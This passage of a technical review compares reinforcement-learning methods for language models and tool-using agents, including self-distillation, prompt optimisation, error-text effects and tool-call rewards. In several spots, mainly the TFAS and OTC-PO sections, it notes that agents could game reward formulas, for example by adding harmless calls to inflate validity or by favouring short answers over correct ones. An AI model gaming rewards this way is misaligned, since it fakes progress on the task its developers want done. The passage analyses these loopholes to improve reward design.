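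SDPO also works when the environment returns only a score, since correct answers from the group can serve as feedback. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on four sciences and on choosing the right tool call, with Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B. Average accuracy was 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from one of the ten model-task combinations, Olmo3 on chemistry, where SDPO scored 80.0% and GRPO 56.7%. Without it, SDPO's lead in the published figures is about one point. After five hours of training, GRPO was ahead in biology with both models (59.9% against 56.8%, and 55.8% against 52.8%) and in tool use with Olmo3 (65.0% against 62.1%).

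Averaged over these tasks, SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long as those from a version of GRPO that made one update per batch, as SDPO did, although neither reward included a process cost. On one chemistry question, the SDPO model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO model wrote 5,549 tokens, repeated the same calculation four times and got the answer wrong.

The method depends on the model's ability to use feedback, which improves with model size. It outperformed GRPO by a large margin with Qwen3-8B and slightly with the smallest Qwen3 model, but did worse than GRPO with the older Qwen2.5-1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the largest.

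### Learning before the first success

Textual feedback is most needed when every attempt at a problem fails. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on nine programming problems, one at a time, each of which it had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the original model and 35.6% for a conversation that accumulated the feedback without training.

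Across these nine problems and ten somewhat easier ones, the teacher's initial accuracy was zero on most and below 1% on nearly all. Its probabilities could still guide the student in a better direction, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution. The paper reports a threefold reduction in attempts, but that figure is for reaching a 22% chance of success on the hardest problems. The average number of attempts before the first success fell only from 2,180 to 1,739, counting unsuccessful runs as 2,750 attempts.

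### Training on corrected second attempts

SDPO never checks whether the teacher's preferences would lead to a correct answer. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, add that check at the cost of generating another answer. The model makes an attempt, reads a critique and writes a revision, which the trainer scores. The update then makes a good revision more likely as a response to the original question, with no critique in the prompt:

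$$\nabla \ell = \mathbb{E}\big[(R(y_1) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)\big]$$

Here *x*<sub>0</sub> is the original question, *y*<sub>1</sub> the revision, *R* its reward and *b* a baseline. Song and colleagues use the average reward of the first attempts as the baseline, because the more obvious choice, the average reward of the revisions, fails when the critiques work well. Suppose one of four first attempts succeeds and all four revisions do. Measured against their own average, the revisions would all get an advantage of zero. Subtracting the first attempts' average of 0.25 instead gives each revision +0.75, and this signal disappears only once the model succeeds without help.

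The revisions come from a model that has read the critique. To correct for this, an exact update would weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so if every token of a 500-token revision were 2% less likely without the critique, the weight would be about 0.00004. Song and colleagues found that such weights made training unstable, even with clipping, so they left them out and accepted some bias.

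They also tried training the model to predict the critique of its own attempt, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. This doesn't require correcting the answer. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Llama-3.1-8B solved on its first attempt, without feedback.

| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| GRPO on single attempts | 37.3 | 12.5 | 38.5 |
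| GRPO on attempts and revisions | 35.2 | 95.0 | 38.4 |
| Corrected second attempts | 80.2 | 97.6 | 83.0 |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0 | 97.8 | 90.5 |

Giving GRPO the critiques as extra context taught the model to revise its answers but, except on Binary Matrix, hardly changed its first attempts. The new methods gained less in competition mathematics, scoring between 2 and 8 points higher than single-attempt GRPO on MATH500.

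The content of the critiques mattered, because training on revisions worked less well when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times as many as the learner had. Some of the gain may therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge, which a compiler's error message could not supply.

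### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

A developer can also keep the model fixed and store the lessons in its instructions. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for systems of one or more prompted language models. It runs the system on a few training tasks, then gives a language model the current prompt, the transcripts, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors. That model diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of prompts.

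GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random from those that score best on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. This method gained 12.4 points on average over four tasks. Always revising the prompt with the best average score got stuck early and gained only 6.1 points.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO had 24,000 attempts for each task.

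| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
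| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9. GEPA used most of its attempts to validate prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts. These counts exclude calls to the model that writes the prompts. A longer prompt also adds tokens every time the system runs.

The largest gains came where the original prompt lacked an instruction that is easy to put into words. In HotpotQA, the system searches once, summarises what it found and searches again. The starting prompt for the second search only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version added an instruction to look for what the first search had missed, not rephrase the question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region. GRPO has to find such a rule through trial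 and error, and in 24,000 attempts it improved the HotpotQA score by just one point, though a better-tuned run might have done more.

GRPO won by 6 points on AIME, where the model presumably already understood the task and needed more skill. But developers can also move a prompt to a different model. Prompts that GEPA produced for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0.

### Credit that has nothing to do with the question

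The probability shift that SDPO uses as an advantage may have little to do with solving the problem. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, analysed what it measures. If the probabilities with and without feedback both come from one consistent joint distribution, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \log\frac{P(f \mid x, y_{<t}, y_t)}{P(f \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

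The right-hand side measures how much the token increases the probability of the feedback. In the example above, a reader who sees the closing bracket has reason to suspect that the prompt contained the hint about n. The token advantages across a whole answer add up to the pointwise mutual information between answer and feedback, which is the total evidence each provides about the other. Real models may not satisfy the assumption exactly, so this interpretation is not guaranteed to hold.

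Stock phrases can provide such evidence too. In one programming answer, `import` and "To solve this problem efficiently" got advantages as high as those of tokens that chose the algorithm. To detect this, Shen and colleagues keep the answer and the feedback but replace the question with another one from the batch. If a token remains likely, it probably had little to do with the original question. Their correction, CREDIT, changes the advantage to

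$$R_t(\hat y) = A_t(\hat y) - \lambda \log \pi(\hat y \mid x', f, y_{<t})$$

where *x*′ is the other question and λ is 0.1. Suppose the feedback doubles the probability of two candidate tokens from 0.2 to 0.4, so both have an advantage of 0.69. With the wrong question, one still has a probability of 0.4 and the other drops to 0.004. Their corrected values are 0.78 and 1.25. The generic token keeps its credit, but the specific one now gets more.

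CREDIT raised average accuracy on the sciences and tool use from 66.0% to 67.0% with Qwen3-8B and from 63.8% to 68.2% with Olmo3. More than half of the Olmo3 gain came from biology, where the 95% intervals extend almost 12 points either way. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 49.8% with 1% more computing time. Averaging over more replacement questions gave accuracies between 49.4% and 50.6%, with no clear trend. Strengthening the correction beyond λ = 0.1 lowered accuracy.

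Self-distillation also failed in these experiments when the teacher's prompt contained the model's own reasoning but no solution. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench rose to 57.1% by step 35, then collapsed to 26.7%. Shen and colleagues suspect that without a solution to anchor it, the teacher increasingly reinforced the model's own noise.

### A better teacher can make the student worse

A student can fail to improve even when its teacher performs better than it does. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove this with a choice among three actions in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*. The last two columns show how each probability initially changes, per unit of step size, under SDPO's loss and under their proposed replacement. The calculation assumes an idealised update, the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities.

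| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | Change with SDPO's loss | Change with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.30 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.52 | +0.15 |
| Average reward | – | 0.275 | 0.325 | −0.19 | +0.05 |

SDPO's loss lowers the probability of the mediocre action, which the student chooses far more often than the teacher does. The update changes each token in proportion to its current probability, and the student rarely chooses the excellent action, so most of the lost probability goes to the bad one. The average reward therefore falls at first, even though the teacher is better than the student.

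The replacement is the forward cross-entropy, −Σ *π*<sub>teacher</sub> log *π*<sub>student</sub>, which moves the student directly towards the teacher's probabilities. For small enough steps, this raises reward whenever the teacher is better on average, provided the model can represent the change and the situations it encounters stay the same. Both losses are smallest when the student matches the teacher, so with a fixed teacher either would eventually reach 0.325 in this example. The danger is greater when the teacher changes along with the student, because a decline in one can carry over to the other.

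Agrawal and colleagues also object that SDPO compares probabilities only at the current token, so its update to an early choice doesn't account for differences between student and teacher that the choice leads to later. In their two-step example, SDPO's update never changes the first choice and the average reward stays at 1/3, while an update that includes later differences raises it to 2/5. But if the reward were attached to the option that the fuller update learns to avoid, that update would lower the average to 1/5. Hübotter and colleagues had tried including later differences and found no measurable gain.

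Their method, DistIL, combines the cross-entropy with credit for later differences. It adapts DAgger, an older imitation-learning method in which an expert supplies the right action in situations the learner has reached. On LiveCodeBench, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on 738 mathematics problems that it had failed in all of 512 attempts, with the reference solutions as feedback. The model learned nothing with GRPO, as expected. DistIL raised its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 50.3% to 55.3%, while SDPO ended at 49.6%.

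### Comparing the repairs

All three studies of self-distillation used the same science questions. The table averages each method's accuracy over the four sciences, in percent.

| Study | Model | GRPO | SDPO | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 72.9 | – |
| Shen and colleagues (CREDIT) | Qwen3-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 |
| Agrawal and colleagues (DistIL) | Qwen3-8B | 71.1 | 73.0 | 76.1 |
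| Hübotter and colleagues | Olmo3-7B | 62.7 | 69.5 | – |
| Shen and colleagues (CREDIT) | Olmo3-7B | 52.2 | 64.4 | 68.4 |
| Agrawal and colleagues (DistIL) | Olmo3-7B | 62.7 | 68.8 | 71.9 |

SDPO beats GRPO every time, but with Qwen3-8B its lead ranges from 2 to 10 points, depending mainly on how well GRPO did. The GRPO results in the DistIL study match the original ones to the decimal, so they were probably copied rather than replicated. SDPO's accuracy in biology with Qwen3-8B ranged from 51.8% to 63.6% across the three studies, a wider spread than either repair's average gain. The studies also report the best accuracy reached during training, which hides later declines. In the DistIL study, the share of biology questions that SDPO solved at least once in 16 tries dropped sharply after about 100 steps.

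None of the self-distillation experiments trained an agent over many turns. Even the tool-use task only required the model to map a request to the right call. Hübotter et al. and Shen et al. both leave agents to future work, although the training of Composer 2.5, a commercial coding agent, already uses textual hints.

Hindsight could be misleading in long tasks. Suppose a coding agent searches a repository for ten turns, edits the wrong file and gets an error message containing the name of the right one. A teacher given that message would probably favour opening the right file on the first turn. The agent has no information identifying the file at that point, so training it to match the teacher could teach it to guess file names when it should search. Agrawal and colleagues cite work by Kim and others (2026) that points to a related problem, in which self-distillation can suppress a model's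 uncertainty and make its reasoning worse. Giving the teacher only the feedback available at each turn would reduce the risk, but the trainer would then have to decide which feedback belongs to which turn.

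## The cost of failed calls and retries

An error message can help an agent correct a mistake, but the message and the failed call both stay in the agent's history, and the model rereads them before every later action. *The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) measured how this text affects agents, then trained agents to produce less of it.

### How failure text affects later decisions

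Their measure, error token density, is the share of the history that failed calls and the replies to them take up:

$$\mathrm{ETD}(\tau) = \frac{|\tau_{\mathrm{err}}|}{|\tau|}$$

Here |*τ*| is the number of tokens in the history of an attempt, and |*τ*<sub>err</sub>| is the number of those tokens in malformed calls, crashed calls, actions the environment rejected, and the resulting messages. One long error trace can therefore raise the density more than several short rejections.

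Qwen3-8B succeeded at household tasks in ALFWorld 40.1% of the time when its history contained no error text. Its success rate was between 11.7% and 16.7% when error text filled some but less than 40% of the history, and 6.7% when it filled at least 40%.

These figures alone prove little, because a hard task produces both more errors and more failures, even if the error text does no harm. Failure can also raise the error density, since a successful attempt ends as soon as the task is complete, while a stuck agent may keep issuing bad calls until it runs out of turns.

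To isolate the effect of the text, Wang and colleagues paused attempts a quarter or half of the way through and continued each one with different histories. They inserted either one to three failed turns that had no effect on the environment or the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The state of the environment and the number of remaining actions stayed the same. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, compared with continuing from the original history.

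| Turns inserted | Failed, at a quarter | Neutral, at a quarter | Difference | Failed, at half | Neutral, at half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

Failure text lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. This effect is real but far smaller than the 33-point gap in the raw figures. The extra loss didn't grow steadily with the number of failures, although the loss from neutral text grew steadily with the amount inserted. With three inserted turns, length alone accounts for about two-thirds of the loss, so filling an agent's history with valid but pointless calls should cause much of the same harm.

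Deleting failures instead raised success, by 2.0 to 2.5 points when the researchers removed the latest failed turn and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they removed the latest two. But deletion also shortens the history, so these gains combine the effect of removing failures with the effect of a shorter history. The two results also come from different sets of attempts, since only an agent that has failed at least twice can have two failures removed. Some of those agents may have been stuck in a loop, which would explain why removing failures helped them so much more.

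### Why agents repeat a call that just failed

Part of the harm may come from models copying their own failed calls. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated tool calls. Every model became more likely to write a particular faulty call once that call and its error message were in the history. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the one that failed rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it.

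When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, 83% of the effect remained, so most of it came from the text of the call itself rather than from models misreading the error. A more detailed message that named the right argument made no clear difference, but one that quoted the failed call made a repeat more likely.

He then let Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 tasks, always choosing the most likely next token, and varied what the model saw after a failure.

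| History after a failed call | Tasks solved (%) | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 42 | 31 |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58 | 24 |
| A short description of the error, without the call | 33 | 16 |
| Nothing, because the failed turn is deleted | 33 | 80 |
| The call and its error message, with exact repeats blocked | 42 | 8 |

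Deleting the failure led to the most repetition because it restores the exact history that produced the bad call, and a model that always picks the most likely token then makes the same call again. This result does not necessarily contradict the gains from deletion on ALFWorld, because the two tests differ. Gumaan deleted every failure as it happened. Wang and colleagues made a single deletion partway through an attempt and kept any later turns in the history, so their larger model did not necessarily return to the situation in which it had failed.

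Blocking exact repeats reduced repetition but left the success rate at 42%, partly because the model often wrote prose when it should have called a tool. The instruction raised the success rate, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the gain. Within each model family, larger models were less prone to repetition, so these results may have little relevance to the agents that companies now deploy.

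### Turning valid calls into a second advantage

Editing the history limits the damage after a call has failed. Wang and colleagues used training to make failures rarer in the first place. Their method, TFAS (tool-feedback advantage shaping), needs no judge or step labels, because the environment already reports whether each call worked. It scores an attempt by its share of valid calls:

$$R^{\mathrm{tool}} = \frac{\text{valid calls}}{\text{all calls}}$$

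An attempt with no calls scores 0, so an agent can't earn a perfect score by avoiding its tools. TFAS normalises these scores within the group, as GRPO does with final rewards, and mixes the result with the ordinary success advantage:

$$\hat A = (1-\lambda)A^{\mathrm{acc}} + \lambda A^{\mathrm{tool}}$$

Suppose four attempts at a task all succeed, with 100%, 90%, 80% and 50% of their calls valid. Their success advantages are all zero, so GRPO with a binary reward would get no training signal from them. The valid shares have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.187, which gives validity advantages of +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. With λ = 0.5, the final advantages are +0.53, +0.27, 0 and −0.80, so the update favours the successes with a higher share of valid calls.

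TFAS also produces an update when every attempt fails, but then it rewards only validity. An agent that opens the same drawer 20 times may get a perfect score. An agent with three failed calls out of six can also raise its share of valid calls from 50% to 75% by adding six harmless ones.

### Why the order of normalisation matters

A simpler design would add the two rewards first and normalise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can erase differences between attempts. For example, if there are two attempts with two pass-or-fail rewards and the first attempt earns neither, the normalised advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the second earns one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately before adding them doubles the advantages to −1.41 and +1.41 when the second attempt earns both.

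Adding the rewards first also changes the balance between them. Let *σ*<sub>acc</sub> and *σ*<sub>tool</sub> be their standard deviations within a group, and *σ*<sub>sum</sub> that of the weighted total. The advantage is then

$$\hat A = \frac{(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_{\mathrm{acc}}A^{\mathrm{acc}} + \lambda\,\sigma_{\mathrm{tool}}A^{\mathrm{tool}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{sum}}}$$

If half the attempts succeed, *σ*<sub>acc</sub> is 0.5. If the valid shares have a standard deviation of 0.05, success has ten times as much influence as validity, even with equal weights. In a group where all attempts have the same outcome, the weight λ cancels out and validity has its full effect, as the prediction reward did in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. With TFAS, λ still applies in such groups.

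But separate normalisation can magnify trivial differences. Suppose, for example, that a group has eight attempts with 50 calls each. Four attempts succeed and four fail, and the only invalid call is in one of the successful attempts.

| Attempts | TFAS, λ = 0.5 | TFAS, λ = 0.17 | Rewards added first, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three successes without errors | +0.69 | +0.89 | +1.01 |
| One success with one invalid call | −0.82 | +0.38 | +0.97 |
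| Four failures without errors | −0.31 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

With λ = 0.5, TFAS penalises the success with one bad call more heavily than the failures. Wang and colleagues used λ = 0.17 on ALFWorld, which avoids the problem in this example, but 0.5 in their other two environments. In one of those two, they found that accuracy fell when λ was too large.

A designer could prevent the reversal by rewarding validity only in attempts that succeed. Liu and colleagues did this with a reward for short answers, which their models otherwise maximised at the expense of correctness. When they gave the reward only to correct answers, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers grew from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the invented group, the same rule would give the successful attempt with one invalid call +0.98. But groups in which every attempt fails would again produce no update.

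Separate normalisation doesn't remove conflicts between goals either. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) points out that adding normalised advantages still implicitly weights the rewards, and that conflicting rewards can still interfere with each other.

### What TFAS achieved

The experiments tested two model sizes in each of three environments: ALFWorld, ReTool and OpenThinkImg. In ReTool, agents use Python to solve competition mathematics problems. In OpenThinkImg, they use visual tools to answer questions about charts. "Added reward" means the trainer added the valid share to the success reward before normalising. All figures are percentages.

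| Setting | Accuracy, success only | Accuracy, added reward | Accuracy, TFAS | Error density, success only | Error density, added reward | Error density, TFAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReTool, 4B | 50.4 | 52.5 | 54.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| ReTool, 8B | 55.1 | 56.2 | 58.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| OpenThinkImg, 4B | 44.3 | 46.5 | 49.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| OpenThinkImg, 8B | 49.2 | 49.5 | 52.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
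| ALFWorld, 4B | 17.8 | 20.9 | 24.3 | 23.7 | 36.1 | 10.1 |
| ALFWorld, 8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 41.2 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 2.8 |

TFAS had the highest accuracy and the lowest error density in every setting. The largest gain was on ALFWorld with Qwen3-8B, from 31.2% to 41.2%, and three training runs of each kind gave similar results. The ReTool scores are less certain because they come from only the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

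The added reward raised error density in three of the six settings. On ALFWorld with the 4B model, the share of attempts with any error fell from 84.2% to 66.7%, but error density rose from 23.7% to 36.1%, meaning that errors filled much more of the history in the attempts that had them.

The baseline on ALFWorld was weak. Training on success alone did not improve Qwen3-8B over the 31.4% it solved untrained, but training lasted only 23 steps. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, quote 72.8% for GRPO on the same benchmark with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because that setup allows 50 moves per attempt. Still, TFAS may mainly speed up early learning, and these experiments don't show whether its lead would last with longer training.

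It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from cleaner histories. Wang and colleagues note that the settings rank in the same order by relative reduction in error density as by gain in accuracy. But with the 4B model on ALFWorld, the added reward improved accuracy even though error density rose by half. The published rates for Qwen3-8B also imply that the success rate among error-free attempts rose from about 33% to 39%. Those attempts contained no failure text under either kind of training, so TFAS probably also taught the agent something useful about the environment.

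A model that makes fewer errors doesn't always succeed more often. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs and added a reward for code that ran without crashing. On CodeContests, the share of programs that crashed fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell slightly, from 65.8% to 65.6%. On three other benchmarks, the share of tests passed fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points.

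### When a failed call is worth making

TFAS counts failures but not where they occur, so a failed call in a successful run with few failures still becomes more likely, as with GRPO. It also treats all failures alike. A coding agent might call an unfamiliar function to see which arguments it rejects, or run a program to reproduce a crash. Both can count as failures even though they give the agent the information it needs.

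How much an agent loses when failures are penalized depends on what the failures reveal. According to Dupty and colleagues, an agent loses no information by avoiding failed actions if they all return the same message and none of them changes the environment. ALFWorld roughly meets these conditions, but code execution does not, because different error messages reveal different mistakes. SDPO's gains from training on error messages depended on that information.

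Evidence that such penalties make agents too cautious is mixed. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) subtracted 0.5 from the reward when a mathematics model wrote code that would not run. The penalty did not improve accuracy, and they suspect that the model wrote overly simple code to avoid errors. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether. Penalties on the number of calls carry the same risk. However, agents trained with TFAS recovered from errors more often than those trained with the success reward in five of the six settings. On ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B completed 52.4% of the attempts in which it had made an error, up from 21.0% with the success reward. The exception was the 4B model on OpenThinkImg, whose rate fell from 19.4% to 10.7%.

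Penalising only repeated failures leaves more room to explore. Dupty and colleagues charge an agent a fortieth of the success reward whenever it receives an observation that it has already seen in the same attempt. The first failure therefore costs nothing, but another one with the same message does. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld for 100 steps with and without this penalty and tested both versions in unfamiliar rooms:

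| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that repeat an earlier observation | 61.8% | 36.6% |
| Different locations visited | 4.87 | 6.88 |
| Attempts in which the agent finds the target object | 64.8% | 85.9% |
| Invalid actions after the first, per attempt | 10.12 | 5.09 |

The penalised agent explored more because it wasted fewer turns on actions that gave it no new information. The penalty relies on matching text exactly, which suits ALFWorld's fixed messages but could miss repeated errors in a coding environment. A coding agent that sensibly reran a test might also be penalised for getting the same result.

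*CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) instead removes the failed call from the training data. An agent whose code crashes gets a few chances to fix it. If it succeeds, the trainer rewrites the history as though the agent had written the corrected code first. When the failed and corrected code are similar, the trainer keeps the original reasoning and swaps only the code; otherwise it replaces the reasoning as well. It then recomputes the probability of the corrected code given the new history, which no longer contains the error message.

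Unlike TFAS, this method locates the failure and supplies a replacement. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 67.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 59.4% for ordinary training, and 54.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 49.5%. But a model that sees only clean histories gets no practice recovering from errors, the main skill that multi-turn training improved in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. To preserve that skill in Qwen2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues left 30% of the attempts unedited.

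### Retrying with and without an explanation

Agents can also fail a task without making an invalid call, for instance because they misunderstood what the user wanted. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested what helps in such cases on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. They allowed agents up to five retries after a failure. In one version, the agent learned only that it had failed. In the other, a language model playing the user explained how the result differed from what the task required. The researchers also tried rewriting the instructions in advance to make the requirements explicit, without retries. The table shows average success rates in percent.

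| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, no retries | 57.6 | 70.2 | 50.8 |
| Clearer instructions, no retries | 68.1 | 73.1 | 55.5 |
| Retries after a bare failure signal | 64.5 | 73.2 | 62.3 |
| Retries after an explanation | 73.0 | 77.4 | 72.7 |

Retries with the explanation scored 4 to 10 points higher than the same number of retries without it. GPT-5 did better in one attempt with clear instructions than in up to five retries after being told only that it had failed. But the simulated user could see information from the evaluation, so its explanations were probably better informed than a real user's first complaint would be.

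Like the robot studies, this experiment did not train the agents, but it identified failures that a reward for valid calls cannot address. If the instructions allow two readings and the checker accepts only one, an agent can follow the other without any errors, and TFAS would give it a perfect validity score.

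## Putting a price on tool calls

An agent can make only valid calls and still make far more than it needs. Each extra call takes time and money and lengthens the history. A fixed penalty per call discourages waste, but in the four-attempt example it also rewarded giving up early. Newer methods compare the number of calls in an attempt with an estimate of how many the task requires, and most reward using fewer calls only when the agent succeeds.

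### The fewest calls that worked

*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduced OTC-PO (optimal tool call-controlled policy optimisation), which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the number of tool calls grows. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of the number of calls. The researchers had also tried adding the rewards for correctness and for fewer tool calls, but the model then raised its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

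The factor depends on a reference point, *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same question so far. In the GRPO version, a correct answer with *m* calls earns

$$r = \sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

when *n* is at least 1. A different formula applies when *n* is 0, and it depends on the maximum number of calls, which was four in the search experiments. The table shows the reward for a correct answer.

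| Fewest calls so far | 1 call | 2 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The trainer keeps the lowest number of tool calls it has seen, so the reference point can only fall. An attempt with two calls earns the full reward until the model finds a way to answer with one, after which two calls earn less. If the model guesses the answer correctly even once without searching, then for the rest of training it earns less for looking the answer up than for guessing it.

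OTC-PO's largest reported reduction in tool calls came from its PPO version, which uses a fixed curve instead of a moving reference point because PPO samples only one attempt per question in each update. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, this version cut Qwen2.5-7B's calls from 3.3 to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 44.9% to 44.6%. Across both versions, two model sizes and the two main search datasets, changes in accuracy ranged from −4.8 to +5.3 points.

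*AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the penalty to the problem's difficulty, criticises OTC-PO for a 14.2% drop in accuracy. That figure matches a relative fall from 23.3% to 20.0% on AIME, or one problem out of 30. *AdaTIR*'s own gain on AIME 2024 is 6.6 points, or two problems, with 44.4% fewer calls.

### Three kinds of wasted calls

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) replaced the moving reference point with a budget for each task, fixed before training. To find out what agents waste calls on, they first collected 221 trajectories from Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on GAIA, a benchmark of long questions that require web searches, files and code, and had another model judge every call. In 82.8% of the trajectories, the agent could have dropped at least one call or merged it with a neighbouring one. The rate was similar for both models (85.7% and 80.2%), and 68.0% of all calls were removable.

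The waste took three forms, and a trajectory could contain more than one. The table covers the 183 trajectories with removable calls.

| Form of waste | Trajectories containing it | Wrong answers among those |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add no new information | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-copies of an earlier call | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Useful clues that the agent never follows up | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common form is also the least harmful. Counting calls measures it fully, but doesn't distinguish repeated calls from others or detect missed clues. In one trajectory, only 5 of 20 calls advanced the task. Six sets of search results included a link to the table with the data for the answer, but the agent ran out of calls without opening it.

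These error rates don't show how much harm each form causes, since a hard question can lead to both repeated searches and a wrong answer. The judge also worked in hindsight, so it would count a sensible search that found nothing as removable, even though the agent couldn't have known the result.

### How CARE-PO scores an attempt

CARE-PO sets the budget for a task from a successful trajectory. A judge model reduces the trajectory to its essential steps and lists the facts that the agent has to find. The number of essential steps becomes the budget *B*. A second prompt checks the result. The 300 training tasks have budgets of 3 to 5 calls, while the original trajectories used 7 to 12.

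Let *c* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let Cov be the share of the listed facts that appear in the agent's tool outputs. The reward is the value of what the agent delivered multiplied by an efficiency factor:

$$R = \big[c + (1-c)\,b\,\mathrm{Cov}\big]\cdot\big[1 + 0.5\tanh(\gamma(1-u))\big]$$

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1-\mathrm{Cov})$$

A correct answer is worth 1 before the efficiency factor, and a failed attempt earns partial credit of up to *b* for the facts found. The cost *u* counts an exact repeat of a tool call twice and includes a penalty of up to one full budget for missing facts. The constant γ sets how steeply the reward falls as *u* rises. The table applies the formula to correct answers with a budget of 5 and γ = 1.

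| Attempt | Cost *u* | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 calls, all facts found | 0.6 | 1.19 |
| 5 calls, all facts found | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 calls including 2 repeats, all facts found | 1.4 | 0.81 |
| 10 calls, all facts found | 2.0 | 0.62 |
| 3 calls, half the facts found | 1.1 | 0.95 |
| No calls | 1.0 | 1.00 |

A correct guess therefore earns no more than a correct answer that used the whole budget. Because the budget stays fixed, five useful calls earn 1.00 throughout training. If the judge sets the budget too low or too high, the penalty per call is wrong, but if two runs reach the same outcome and find the same facts, the one with fewer calls still scores higher.

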